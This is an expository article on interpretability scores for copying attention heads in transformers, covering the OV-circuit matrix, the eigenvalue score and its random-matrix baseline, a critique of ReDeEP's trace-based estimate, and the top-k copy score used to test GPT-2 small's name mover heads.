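# Copying scores for attention heads: positive eigenvalues and top-k token recovery

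## How an attention head turns an attended token into a prediction

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are mostly common words and fragments of rarer ones, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some heads copy, meaning that when they attend to the token "Mary", the model becomes more likely to produce "Mary" next. Researchers commonly look for copying heads with two scores, the eigenvalue score and the top-k recovery score. Each score summarizes one very large matrix per head as a single number, computed largely from the model's weights (the numbers set by training), with little or no need to run the model on text.

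### From a token to the logits

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard example, is a convenient size for tracing a token through the model. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, according to the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the guide to TransformerLens, a software library for examining such models. The example sentence comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022): "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and GPT-2 small usually completes such sentences correctly.

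The model first looks up "Mary" in its embedding matrix, $W_E$, which holds one column of 768 numbers for each token. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The stream does no processing of its own. Every component reads from it and adds vectors to it, which is how components communicate. An added vector stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

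An attention head's value matrix, $W_V$, compresses the 768 numbers in this stream at the position of "Mary" into 64, so the head reads only part of the information there. Its output matrix, $W_O$, expands those 64 numbers back into 768, and the head adds the result to the stream at the position of the final "to", where the model predicts the next token.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the stream at "to" into 50,257 logits, one raw score for each candidate next token. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. A gap of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as another. Over 100,000 sentences like the example, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.56 logits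 between the right name and the wrong one, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

### Attending and writing

An attention head computes how much to attend to each position and, separately, what to write based on the information there.

The first job belongs to two further matrices. One produces a query vector from the stream at the current position, the other produces a key vector from the stream at each position up to and including the current one, and the match between query and key gives each position a score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, then (leaving out constant terms) the head writes

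$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the head's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The current position $i$ appears in the formula only through $A_{ij}$, so the head writes the same vector for "Mary" at every current position, scaled by $A_{ij}$.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of small transformers on this split and reports mistakes in trained models that follow from it. Suppose a single head attends to "keep" and helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". What the head writes about "keep" cannot depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", so it must also make the mistaken phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

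"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify studying the writing half alone. The model runs once on a text while every attention weight is recorded, then runs again with the weights fixed at those values. In the second run, the queries and keys no longer affect the output. If the model has only attention layers, and layer normalisation is ignored, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, so doubling an input doubles its contribution and the contributions of different inputs add. A linear function can be written as a matrix, which can be multiplied out and inspected.

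This technique is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces computations in image-generating diffusion models, keeps the value and output matrices and fixes the attention probabilities. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes attention patterns to make a model linear around one prompt. Freezing attention leaves unexplained when the head attends to a token. The resulting matrix describes the effect of attending to "Mary", and it would be the same even if the head never attended to names.

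### The full OV matrix

Chaining the steps together gives the object that both scores summarise:

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E .$$

Read from right to left, $M$ takes a token, embeds it, passes it through the head and converts the result into logits. Its rows and columns both run over the vocabulary. The column for a source token lists the logit changes caused by attending to that token with full weight. Here is an invented $M$ for a model with three tokens:

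| | attend to "Mary" | attend to "John" | attend to "store" |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in logit of "Mary" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| change in logit of "John" | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| change in logit of "store" | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The first column shows that a head that puts all its attention on "Mary" raises the logit of "Mary" by 4 and that of "John" by 1, and lowers that of "store" by 2. Real heads spread their attention, so their effect is an average of the columns, weighted by attention. With weights of 0.7 on "Mary", 0.2 on "John" and 0.1 on "store", the three logits change by 3.0, 1.3 and −1.7. The logit of "Mary" rises by 1.7 more than that of "John", which multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 5.5.

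Each diagonal entry (4, 3 and −1 here) is a self-logit, the effect of attending to a token on that token's own logit. This head copies the two names and mildly suppresses "store". But a self-logit means little without the rest of its column, because if every entry in the first column were 4, attending to "Mary" would not change any of the probabilities.

Some papers and most code write the product in the opposite order. TransformerLens computes $W_E W_V W_O W_U$, as do Elhelo and Geva (2024) in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, so source tokens are rows. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, apologises for the mismatch, which arises because mathematicians put the matrix to the left of the vector and programmers put it to the right. A reader could easily mistake the bottom row of the table for a column and conclude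 that attending to "store" lowers "Mary" by 2, when attending to "Mary" actually lowers "store". Transposing a matrix preserves its diagonal and its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue score is the same in either convention. The top-k recovery score ranks the entries for one source token against each other, so ranking along the wrong axis can change it considerably.

For GPT-2 small, $M$ has 50,257 rows and as many columns, or about 2.5 billion entries, and there is one such matrix for each of the 144 heads. But the two weight matrices behind each $M$ hold fewer than 100,000 numbers in total. Everything the head transmits passes through the 64 numbers of the value vector, so the rank of $M$, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, is at most 64. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe the same fact in terms of the residual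 stream, where a head can read from and write to only a small subspace.

The low rank of $M$ rules out perfect copying. To raise each token's own logit and leave all others unchanged, a head would need an $M$ with non-zero entries along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and such a matrix has rank 50,257. A real head has to let tokens share directions, so when it raises the logit for "Mary" it also raises or lowers many others. But even in a low-rank matrix, every token's own entry can be the largest in its column. For example, if each token has a different vector of the same length in a 64-dimensional space, and each entry of the matrix is the dot product of two tokens' vectors, then the largest entry in every column is on the diagonal, and the matrix has rank at most 64.

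The eigenvalue score uses the eigenvalues of $M$. An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted mixture of tokens, $v$, that $M$ sends to a multiple of itself, $Mv = \lambda v$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of that same mixture, and if it is negative, attending to the mixture lowers them. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case they come in pairs and correspond to $M$ rotating mixtures into one another. In the invented example, "store" alone is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, because attending to it changes only its own logit. The other two eigenvalues are about 4.6 and 2.4 and belong to mixtures of all three tokens. A matrix of rank 64 has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, however large the vocabulary is.

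### What the matrix leaves out

GPT-2 small contains two things that the formula for $M$ omits, and one of them is much more troublesome than the other.

The milder one is layer normalisation. Whenever a component reads the residual stream, and again just before the unembedding, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Everything except the division is fixed linear arithmetic plus a constant, and researchers can fold the linear part into the neighbouring weight matrices. The divisor depends on the text but is always positive, and researchers who trace circuits often hold it fixed at the value it took on that text, as *DifFRACT* does. Once the linear parts are folded in and the constants set aside, the division can rescale a column of $M$ but cannot change the signs or order of its entries.

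An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows each attention layer and works on every position separately. In GPT-2 small, it expands the stream's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. The nonlinear function makes MLP layers harder to analyze than the OV path, because they can't be multiplied out into a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by studying models without MLP layers, which they call a major weakness of their work because these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

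$W_E$ may therefore be the wrong input for $M$, because earlier layers have added a good deal to the original embedding by the time a head in layer 9 reads the position of "Mary". In Nanda's example, "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head at "in" attends to "Tower" and raises the logit of "Paris", because earlier layers have already written the building's location into the residual stream at "Tower". The column of $M$ for the token "Tower" alone would not show this. $M$ also includes only the direct path from the head to the logits, so it misses whatever later heads and MLP layers do with the head's output.

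### Copying, and why researchers want a test for it

At its simplest, copying means that attending to a token raises that token's logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this meaning to define induction heads, the best-known family of copying heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Michael Jordan", for example, the head raises the logit of "Jordan" after the next "Michael". Name mover heads, which Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small, attend to a name earlier in the sentence and raise that name's logit. They do the last step in the example above, copying "Mary" to the end of the sentence. GPT-2 small also has negative heads, which lower the logit of the token they attend to.

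The simple meaning of copying leaves out some behaviour that could reasonably be called copying. GPT-2-style tokenisers often represent "Ralph" as one token when a space precedes it and as two, "R" and "alph", when none does. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to the whole word and then promote "alph". This repeats the name, but the promoted token is different from the attended one. They also saw heads in somewhat larger models that carry over gender, number or tense from nearby words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes induction heads that copy whole multi-token words and also help translate words, where the output shares a meaning with the source but perhaps no tokens. A test based on self-logits will tend to miss heads like these or detect them only by luck.

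Even so, an automatic test is useful, partly because there are so many heads. Llama-3.1 70B, the largest model that Elhelo and Geva examined, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in all, each with an $M$ too big for anyone to read. They also argue against studying heads by running them on sample texts. A head may behave differently on texts outside the sample, a thorough search could mean running the model over its whole training corpus, and the examples that most activate a head can mislead the person studying them. A test based on the weights can be applied to any token.

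Scoring each head separately assumes that the head is the right unit, which is open to doubt. In a four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, attention to the previous token was spread over most of the heads in one layer, although one head showed it most strongly. That result is more about where heads attend than what they write, but it is a reason to doubt that every copying operation is contained in a single $M$.

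Copying also looks like the easiest behaviour to measure with a single number. Elhage and colleagues point out that copying maps a vector to itself, whereas a test for turning countries into capitals would need a list of the right answers. Eigenvalues measure how far a matrix returns vectors to their own direction, so Elhage and colleagues proposed summarising a head by the extent to which the eigenvalues of $M$ are positive. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) still uses this score in its analysis of a two-head model and describes one of the heads as a copying head.

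## The eigenvalue score: definition, calculation and what it implies

Elhage and colleagues base their case on positive eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits when a head attends to it. They suggest that the mixture could be as broad as all plural words, or as narrow as one word with different capitalisations, with and without a leading space.

Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so it is more accurate to picture two opposed sets of tokens, such as singular words and plural words. Tokens in each set raise the logits of their own set and lower those of the other. The invented matrix for "Mary", "John" and "store" has an eigenvector of this kind, with entries of 1 for "Mary", 0.62 for "John" and −0.47 for "store". Its eigenvalue, about 4.6, is the matrix's largest. Multiplying the eigenvector by $M$ gives about 4.6,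 2.9 and −2.2, which is about 4.6 times the original entries.

Attention weights are positive, so no head can attend to "store" with a weight of −0.47. But a head can shift attention from one token to another, and because $M$ is linear, a negative weight can represent the attention taken away. In the invented matrix, moving all the attention from "John" to "Mary" changes the three logits by 3, −2 and −1. A head needs this kind of contrast to pick one name over another.

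Negative eigenvalues indicate suppression, and *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes heads near the negative extreme. Every second-layer head in its model has an OV circuit resembling a negative identity matrix. These heads attend to vectors similar to the current one and add the negative of those vectors. They are negative copying heads by their eigenvalue scores. Suppression can also happen inside the model, well before any prediction. Elhage and colleagues saw heads with large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$ that mostly attend to the current token, and suspect these heads delete information from the residual stream.

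In a complex pair $a \pm bi$, the real and imaginary parts measure different things. Suppose that attending to token P raises P by 1 and Q by 2, and that attending to Q raises Q by 1 and lowers P by 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 1 \pm 2i .$$

The real part, 1, is how much of each token maps to itself, and the imaginary part, 2, is how much maps to the other token. If the real part were 0, the map would be a pure rotation, with no copying.

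### The score and the count

To reduce a head's eigenvalues to one number, TransformerLens uses the formula

$$\text{eigenvalue score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which its guide calls "a bit of a hack" that seems to work well in practice. The imaginary parts cancel within each pair, so the numerator is real and the score lies between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 only if every non-zero eigenvalue is real and positive.

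Geometrically, an eigenvalue of size $r$ at angle $\theta$ from the positive real axis adds $r\cos\theta$ to the numerator and $r$ to the denominator. The score is therefore an average of the cosines, weighted by the eigenvalues' sizes. For example, the pair $1 \pm 2i$ adds 2 to the numerator and $2\sqrt{5}$, or about 4.47, to the denominator, so on its own it would give a score of 0.45.

The positive-eigenvalue count is a different statistic. It is the plain share of non-zero eigenvalues whose real part is positive, whatever their size or imaginary part. The two can be far apart:

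| Non-zero eigenvalues | Eigenvalue score | Positive-eigenvalue count |
|---|---|---|
| 10, −1, −1, −1 | 7/13 ≈ 0.54 | 25% |
| −10, 1, 1, 1 | −7/13 ≈ −0.54 | 75% |
| 1 + 2i, 1 − 2i | 0.45 | 100% |
| 4.6, 2.4, −1 (the invented matrix) | 0.75 | 67% |

In the first row, one large positive eigenvalue outweighs three small negative ones in the score but not in the count. The two statistics carry the same information only when all the eigenvalues are real and equal in size. The score is then twice the count minus 1, so even then a count of one half corresponds to a score of 0.

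Papers fairly often confuse the ratio with the fraction of eigenvalues that are positive. Olsson and colleagues compute the ratio but describe it as measuring what fraction of the eigenvalues are positive versus negative. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* gives the formula for the ratio, labels it "the fraction of positive eigenvalues", and then reports a value of −0.65, although a fraction cannot be negative. For the matrix that determines where one head attends, it lists eigenvalues of about −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i. These sum to −0.6 and their absolute values sum to about 10.8, so the ratio is −0.06, as the paper reports. But two of the three eigenvalues have positive real parts, so the fraction is two thirds.

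*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives a third version, attributing to Elhage and colleagues the number of positive *real* eigenvalues. Read strictly, this excludes complex pairs, so $1 \pm 2i$ would contribute nothing. Readers should check which formula a paper uses before comparing its "copying score" with others.

### From 50,257 rows to 64

Finding the eigenvalues of a matrix with 50,257 rows sounds expensive, and done directly it would be. The low rank of $M$ gives a way around it. In GPT-2 small, the chain of matrices narrows to 64 numbers at the value vector, so it is natural to split $M$ there:

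$$M = AB, \qquad A = W_U W_O \;\;(50{,}257 \times 64), \qquad B = W_V W_E \;\;(64 \times 50{,}257).$$

Multiplying the same two factors in the other order gives a 64 × 64 matrix, $BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $M$.

To see why, suppose $ABv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda \neq 0$, and let $u = Bv$. Then

$$BA\,u = B(ABv) = B(\lambda v) = \lambda u .$$

The vector $u$ cannot be zero, because then $ABv$ would be zero and so would $\lambda$. So $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $BA$. Conversely, if $BAu = \lambda u$ with $\lambda \neq 0$, then $v = Au$ is an eigenvector of $AB$ with the same eigenvalue. Each nonzero eigenvalue also has the same multiplicity in both matrices, because the characteristic polynomials of $AB$ and $BA$ differ only by a power of the variable. The remaining eigenvalues of $M$, at least 50,193 of them, are zero, so they add nothing to either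 sum in the score.

Each eigenvector of the small matrix is a pattern in the head's value vector. If this pattern is written out as logits, and those logits are treated as a mixture of tokens and read back in through the head, the result is the same pattern multiplied by its eigenvalue $\lambda$.

Given $A$ and $B$, forming $M$ takes about 160 billion multiplications per head, while forming $BA$ takes about 200 million. Computing $W_E W_U$ first reduces the work further, because that matrix is only 768 by 768 and is the same for all 144 heads. TransformerLens uses a class that keeps matrices in factored form to compute the scores of every head in GPT-2 small "in a few seconds".

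The factored form also keeps rounding error from distorting the count of positive eigenvalues. The TransformerLens guide gives an example with a 5×5 matrix of rank 2, whose non-zero eigenvalues are −6.29 and 2.31. A standard routine applied to the full matrix returns three more values that should be exactly zero. Instead, one is positive and two are negative, all smaller than a millionth in magnitude. Counting signs over all five gives 40% positive instead of the correct 50%. With some 50,000 such values, as in GPT-2, the count would be almost entirely numerical noise. The score, −0.46 in this example, hardly changes, because near-zero eigenvalues contribute almost nothing to it.

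Swapping the factors preserves the non-zero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For example, if $A$ is the column $(1, 0)$ and $B$ is the row $(0, 1)$, then $AB$ has a norm of 1 and $BA$ is 0, although neither has a non-zero eigenvalue. Elhage and colleagues later found that their software had made this swap when computing Frobenius norms. The error made one diagram inaccurate, about how heads in different layers combine, but did not affect the copying results.

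### The numerator is the sum of the self-logits

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For $M$, those entries are the self-logits, so the trace is the sum of each token's effect on its own logit, taken over the whole vocabulary. It is also the numerator of the eigenvalue score.

The proof compares two ways of writing the characteristic polynomial of an $n \times n$ matrix. In terms of the eigenvalues,

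$$\det(tI - M) = (t-\lambda_1)(t-\lambda_2)\cdots(t-\lambda_n),$$

and multiplying out the brackets gives $-\sum_i \lambda_i$ as the coefficient of $t^{n-1}$. Expanding the determinant directly gives a sum of products of entries. A product that uses any off-diagonal entry must miss at least two diagonal ones, so it contains at most $t^{n-2}$. Only the product of the diagonal, $(t-M_{11})(t-M_{22})\cdots(t-M_{nn})$, can contribute to $t^{n-1}$, and its coefficient there is $-\sum_i M_{ii}$. The two coefficients have to agree, so

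$$\sum_i \lambda_i = \sum_i M_{ii} = \operatorname{tr}(M).$$

In the invented matrix, the self-logits are 4, 3 and −1, which sum to 6. The eigenvalues, 4.6, 2.4 and −1, also sum to 6. The absolute values of the eigenvalues sum to 8, so the score is 6/8 = 0.75, as shown in the table.

For GPT-2 small, then, the numerator is 50,257 times the average self-logit. The score is positive exactly when that average is positive, which makes precise Elhage and colleagues' remark that a matrix with positive eigenvalues is "copying on average". The average gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however often it appears in text, so " the" counts as much as " RandomRedditor", which GPT-2 almost never has to predict. A head could copy a few hundred names strongly and still get a low score if it mildly suppressed the other 50,000 tokens.

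The denominator distinguishes the score from a plain average. The matrix for P and Q above and the 2×2 identity matrix both have self-logits of 1 and 1, and so a trace of 2. The identity scores 1 and the other matrix scores 0.45, because rotation increases the eigenvalues' absolute values without changing their sum. Dividing by $\sum_i|\lambda_i|$ also removes overall scale, so making $M$ ten times larger multiplies the trace by ten but leaves the score unchanged.

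### What a head with random weights would score

Whether 0.3 is a high score depends on what a head would get by chance. Elhage and colleagues use the real Ginibre matrix as their reference. This is a square matrix with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution, much like a network's weights before training. Its eigenvalues are distributed symmetrically about zero, so positive and negative ones are equally likely, and most are complex.

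Random matrix theory gives the score to expect from a random matrix. Byun and Forrester (2023) review the main results in *Progress on the study of the Ginibre ensembles II*. For a large $N \times N$ matrix with entries of variance 1, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius $\sqrt{N}$ about evenly. For $N = 64$, the radius is 8 and the average absolute value of the eigenvalues is about 5.3, so the denominator of the score is about 340. The numerator is the trace, which is a sum of 64 independent normal numbers and has a standard deviation of 8. A random 64×64 matrix therefore scores 0, give or take about 0.02.

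An $N \times N$ matrix with independent standard Gaussian entries has on average about $\tfrac12 + \sqrt{2N/\pi}$ exactly real eigenvalues, or just under 7 for $N = 64$. On average, half of those are positive. The chance level is therefore about 5% for eigenvalues that are real and positive, compared with 50% for eigenvalues with a positive real part. If 30% of a head's eigenvalues were real and positive, that would be far above chance, but it would look unremarkable if compared with the 50% figure. The probability that all 64 eigenvalues are real is $2^{-1008}$.

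A few real eigenvalues are not evidence of copying, because random matrices can have them too. A plot of a random matrix's eigenvalues shows several exactly on the real axis and few just above or below it. *Mean left-right eigenvector self-overlap in the real Ginibre ensemble* (2023) attributes this scarcity to a factor in the density of the complex eigenvalues that shrinks to zero as they approach the axis.

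As Elhage and colleagues note, $M$ is a product of several matrices and not a single Ginibre matrix, but the baseline average is still 0. Before training, the entries of $W_O$ are as likely to be positive as negative, independently of the other matrices, so replacing $W_O$ with $-W_O$ gives an equally probable head. This turns $M$ into $-M$ and reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, so scores of 0.1 and −0.1, for example, are equally likely. The same holds in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, such as GPT-2.

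*On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* (Simm, 2017) proves that a product of $m$ independent $N \times N$ Gaussian matrices has about $\sqrt{2Nm/\pi}$ real eigenvalues. For $N = 64$, four factors give about 13, roughly twice as many as one. The real eigenvalues stay symmetric about zero, but both they and the complex ones cluster closer to it as factors are added, so a few large eigenvalues dominate any sum. This widens the chance spread of the score, to about 0.05 for four factors by the same kind of estimate as before.

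The factors of $M$ are rectangular, so neither calculation applies exactly. Elhage and colleagues report that the OV eigenvalues of their own randomly initialised models appear to follow the Ginibre distribution, which supports the smaller figure. Under either calculation, chance explains scores of a few hundredths at most, so a score of 0.3 must come from training. The head may still not have learned to copy individual tokens, since an eigenvector can represent a set as broad as all plural words.

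### Why positive eigenvalues are not proof of copying

Elhage and colleagues proposed the statistic but said they had found it hard to define "copying matrix". They did not think positive eigenvalues were enough to prove that a matrix copies, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens the head attends to.

The trouble comes from eigenvectors that are not at right angles to each other. Suppose $M$ has a full set of eigenvectors, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. Then $M = V \Lambda V^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and the self-logit of token $t$ is

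$$M_{tt} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, V_{tk}\,(V^{-1})_{kt} .$$

Each self-logit is a weighted sum of the eigenvalues, and for any one token the weights $V_{tk}(V^{-1})_{kt}$ add up to 1. If the eigenvectors are real and orthonormal, then $V^{-1}$ is the transpose of $V$ and the weights are the squares $V_{tk}^2$. These can't be negative, so positive eigenvalues guarantee that no token lowers its own logit. If the eigenvectors aren't orthogonal, some weights can be negative, and a token's self-logit can fall below zero if a large eigenvalue has a negative weight for that token.

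Each eigenvalue's weights also sum to 1 over all tokens, so the self-logits add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the trace. The eigenvalues therefore determine the total of the self-logits but not how it is distributed among the tokens.

The right-angle case would apply if $M$ were symmetric, but nothing in training requires that. Attending to "Mary" would have to change the logit of "John" by exactly as much as attending to "John" changes the logit of "Mary", and the same would have to hold for every pair of tokens. *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) takes the eigenvalues of the OV matrix to be real and positive and mistakenly concludes that the matrix is symmetric and positive definite. A matrix can have real, positive eigenvalues without being symmetric. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) has eigenvalues 1 and 2. A head's OV matrix also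 can't be positive definite, because its rank is far below its size and most of its eigenvalues are zero.

The converse implication is also questionable. Elhage and colleagues write that copying matrices must have positive eigenvalues. But if copying means that every self-logit is positive, only the sum of the eigenvalues has to be positive, because it equals the trace, which is the sum of the self-logits. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has two positive self-logits, but its eigenvalues are 3 and −1.

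"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also considers two other definitions. One looks at the self-logits directly, and the other measures how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or at least has its own logit among the $k$ most raised. All the definitions gave consistent results on the models studied. The paper keeps the eigenvalue score as a working choice and describes it as quite strong evidence of copying, because mostly positive eigenvalues are unlikely by default and matched what manual inspection of the matrices showed. That seems a fair assessment for the small attention-only models in the paper, but the match with manual inspection has to be checked again for each new kind of model.

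### ReDeEP's estimate from the trace

Some later work replaces the eigenvalues with a measure meant to take less compute. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) study why a language model sometimes contradicts correct documents supplied with a question. They suspected that copying heads were involved and wanted a copying score for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta. They describe the original method as finding the proportion of positive eigenvalues of $M$, and object that this takes a lot of compute in models with large hidden sizes.

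Their substitute uses the trace and the Gershgorin circle theorem. The trace is included on the premise that a positive trace suggests more positive than negative eigenvalues. The theorem locates eigenvalues roughly without computing them. For each row $i$ of a matrix $M$, it defines a disc in the complex plane centred on the diagonal entry $M_{ii}$, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these discs. Sun and colleagues collect boundary points from all the discs and count the outliers, meaning points more than 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles. They then rank the heads by fewest outliers and by largest absolute trace, and add the two ranks.

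Factorising $M$ makes its exact eigenvalues quick to compute. Llama-2-7B has a head dimension of 128, so they come from a 128×128 matrix, which takes a fraction of a second. A larger hidden size slows down the matrix products needed to build that matrix, but the trace requires essentially the same products. The Gershgorin discs take much more computation. Their radii are sums of absolute values, and each absolute value has to be taken before summing, so computing the radii exactly means working out every entry of $M$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about a billion entries for each head.

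The eigenvalue score always has the same sign as the trace, because the score's denominator is positive. That sign can differ from the sign of most of the eigenvalues. For example, the eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 have a trace of 7, although three of the four are negative.

Another problem with ranking heads by trace is that the trace grows with the size of a head's weights. A head with eigenvalues 100 and −90 has a trace of 10 and a score of 0.05. Ranked by trace, it comes above a head with eigenvalues 4 and 4, which has a trace of 8 but the maximum score of 1.

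The discs can be informative for a small matrix. In the invented one, the discs for "Mary" and "John" run from 3 to 5 and from 2 to 4 along the real axis, and they contain the two positive eigenvalues. For a matrix as large as $M$ and of such low rank, they give almost no information about signs. A disc lies entirely on one side of zero only if the self-logit is larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Suppose $n$ rows have this property. The submatrix formed by those rows and the matching columns also has it, since removing columns can only shrink the radii. A matrix in which every row has the property is invertible, by a standard theorem, so $M$ must have rank at least $n$. Its rank is at most 128, so at least 31,872 of the 32,000 discs contain zero, and they extend to both sides of it unless they only touch it. Sun and colleagues give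 no reason why a small number of outliers among the boundary points should indicate copying.

The most serious fault is that the score uses the absolute value of the trace, which discards the sign, the only information the trace gave about direction. Reversing the sign of every entry of $M$ doesn't change the absolute trace. It doesn't change the number of outliers either, because the boundary points are mirrored. A head that copies every token therefore gets the same score as a head that suppresses every token by the same amount. This matters for the paper's argument because Sun and colleagues suggest that heads which suppress copying may be one reason the model loses information that its copying heads had found.

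The paper reports correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 between its copying score and two measures of how strongly each head is linked to hallucination. These correlations may still reflect copying if most of the large traces among Llama-2's heads are positive, as most heads' traces were in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model. The paper's ranking can't show whether they are, but the exact eigenvalues could, and computing them for all 1,024 heads would take less work than computing the discs did.

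## The top-k recovery score and the name mover heads it was built to test

The eigenvalue score adds up a head's self-logits over the whole vocabulary, so it can't show whether the head copies any particular token. The top-k recovery score tests tokens one at a time. Wang and colleagues had already found three heads in GPT-2 small that seemed to copy names, and they used this score, which they call the copy score, to check whether the heads really did.

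### Finding the heads

Their study concerns indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. A simple procedure gives the right answer: list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

To build test sentences, Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates with common words for places and objects and with names from a list of 100 English first names. Every name is a single token. Each template comes in two versions, with the two people introduced in opposite orders, so a model that always repeated the first name would be right only half the time. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. Its average probability for the right name is only 49%, because these sentences can continue in many other ways.

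Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that directly affect the gap between the two names' logits. For this they developed a technique they call path patching. They paired each test sentence with a version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. To measure one head's direct effect, they did the following:

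1. Run the model on both sentences and record what every head writes.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the chosen head its output from the three-name sentence and holding every other head to its original output.
3. Let the MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute as usual, and measure how much the gap between the two logits changes.

The swap cannot change any other head's output, so the change in the gap is the chosen head's own effect, including any part that passes through later MLP layers. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 sentence pairs for each head.

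Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. Swapping the output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 shrank the gap considerably, so these heads normally favour the right name. Swapping the output of 10.7 or 11.10 widened it, so these normally work against the right name.

The search finds the same heads when the sentences change. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated it on sentences that mention the right name two or three times, for instance by adding that Mary was happy just before John gives the drink. Discarding repeated names no longer picks out the right one, and the model's average gap falls from 3.48 to 2.12 with two mentions and 1.23 with three. The original name movers still mattered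 just as much, and no other head had a large enough direct effect to be counted among them.

Path patching shows that a head favours the right name but not how. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59, which makes it unlikely that they work in some other way, such as attending to the final "to" and amplifying an answer that earlier heads had already written there. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed that these heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, and called them name mover heads. The copy score tests the copying part of this hypothesis.

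### From a name to a rank

The test simulates a head that puts all its attention on one name:

1. Run the model on a sentence and take the residual stream at the position of a name, say "Mary", after the first MLP layer, which in GPT-2 works almost as part of the embedding.
2. Multiply this vector by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if it attended only to that position.
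3. Apply the model's final layer normalisation and the unembedding, which gives 50,257 logits.
4. Count a success if "Mary" is among the five highest.

The score is the share of successes. For a head $h$ and a set $T$ of tested samples, it is

$$R_k(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\Big[\operatorname{rank}_t\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(W_{OV}\,x_t)\big) \le k\Big],$$

where $x_t$ is the stream at the tested token, LN is the final normalisation, and $\operatorname{rank}_t$ is the place of that token's own logit when all the logits are sorted from highest to lowest. The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues used $k = 5$ and 1,000 samples.

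If we replace $x_t$ with the raw embedding and omit the normalisation, the diagonal entry of $M$ must be among the $k$ largest in its column. In the invented matrix for "Mary", "John" and "store", the two names have the largest entries in their columns, 4 and 3. The entry for "store" is −1, below the two zeros in its column, so the matrix scores 2/3 with $k = 1$. Adding the same number to every entry of a column doesn't change the ranks, so a head can't improve its score by raising every logit equally.

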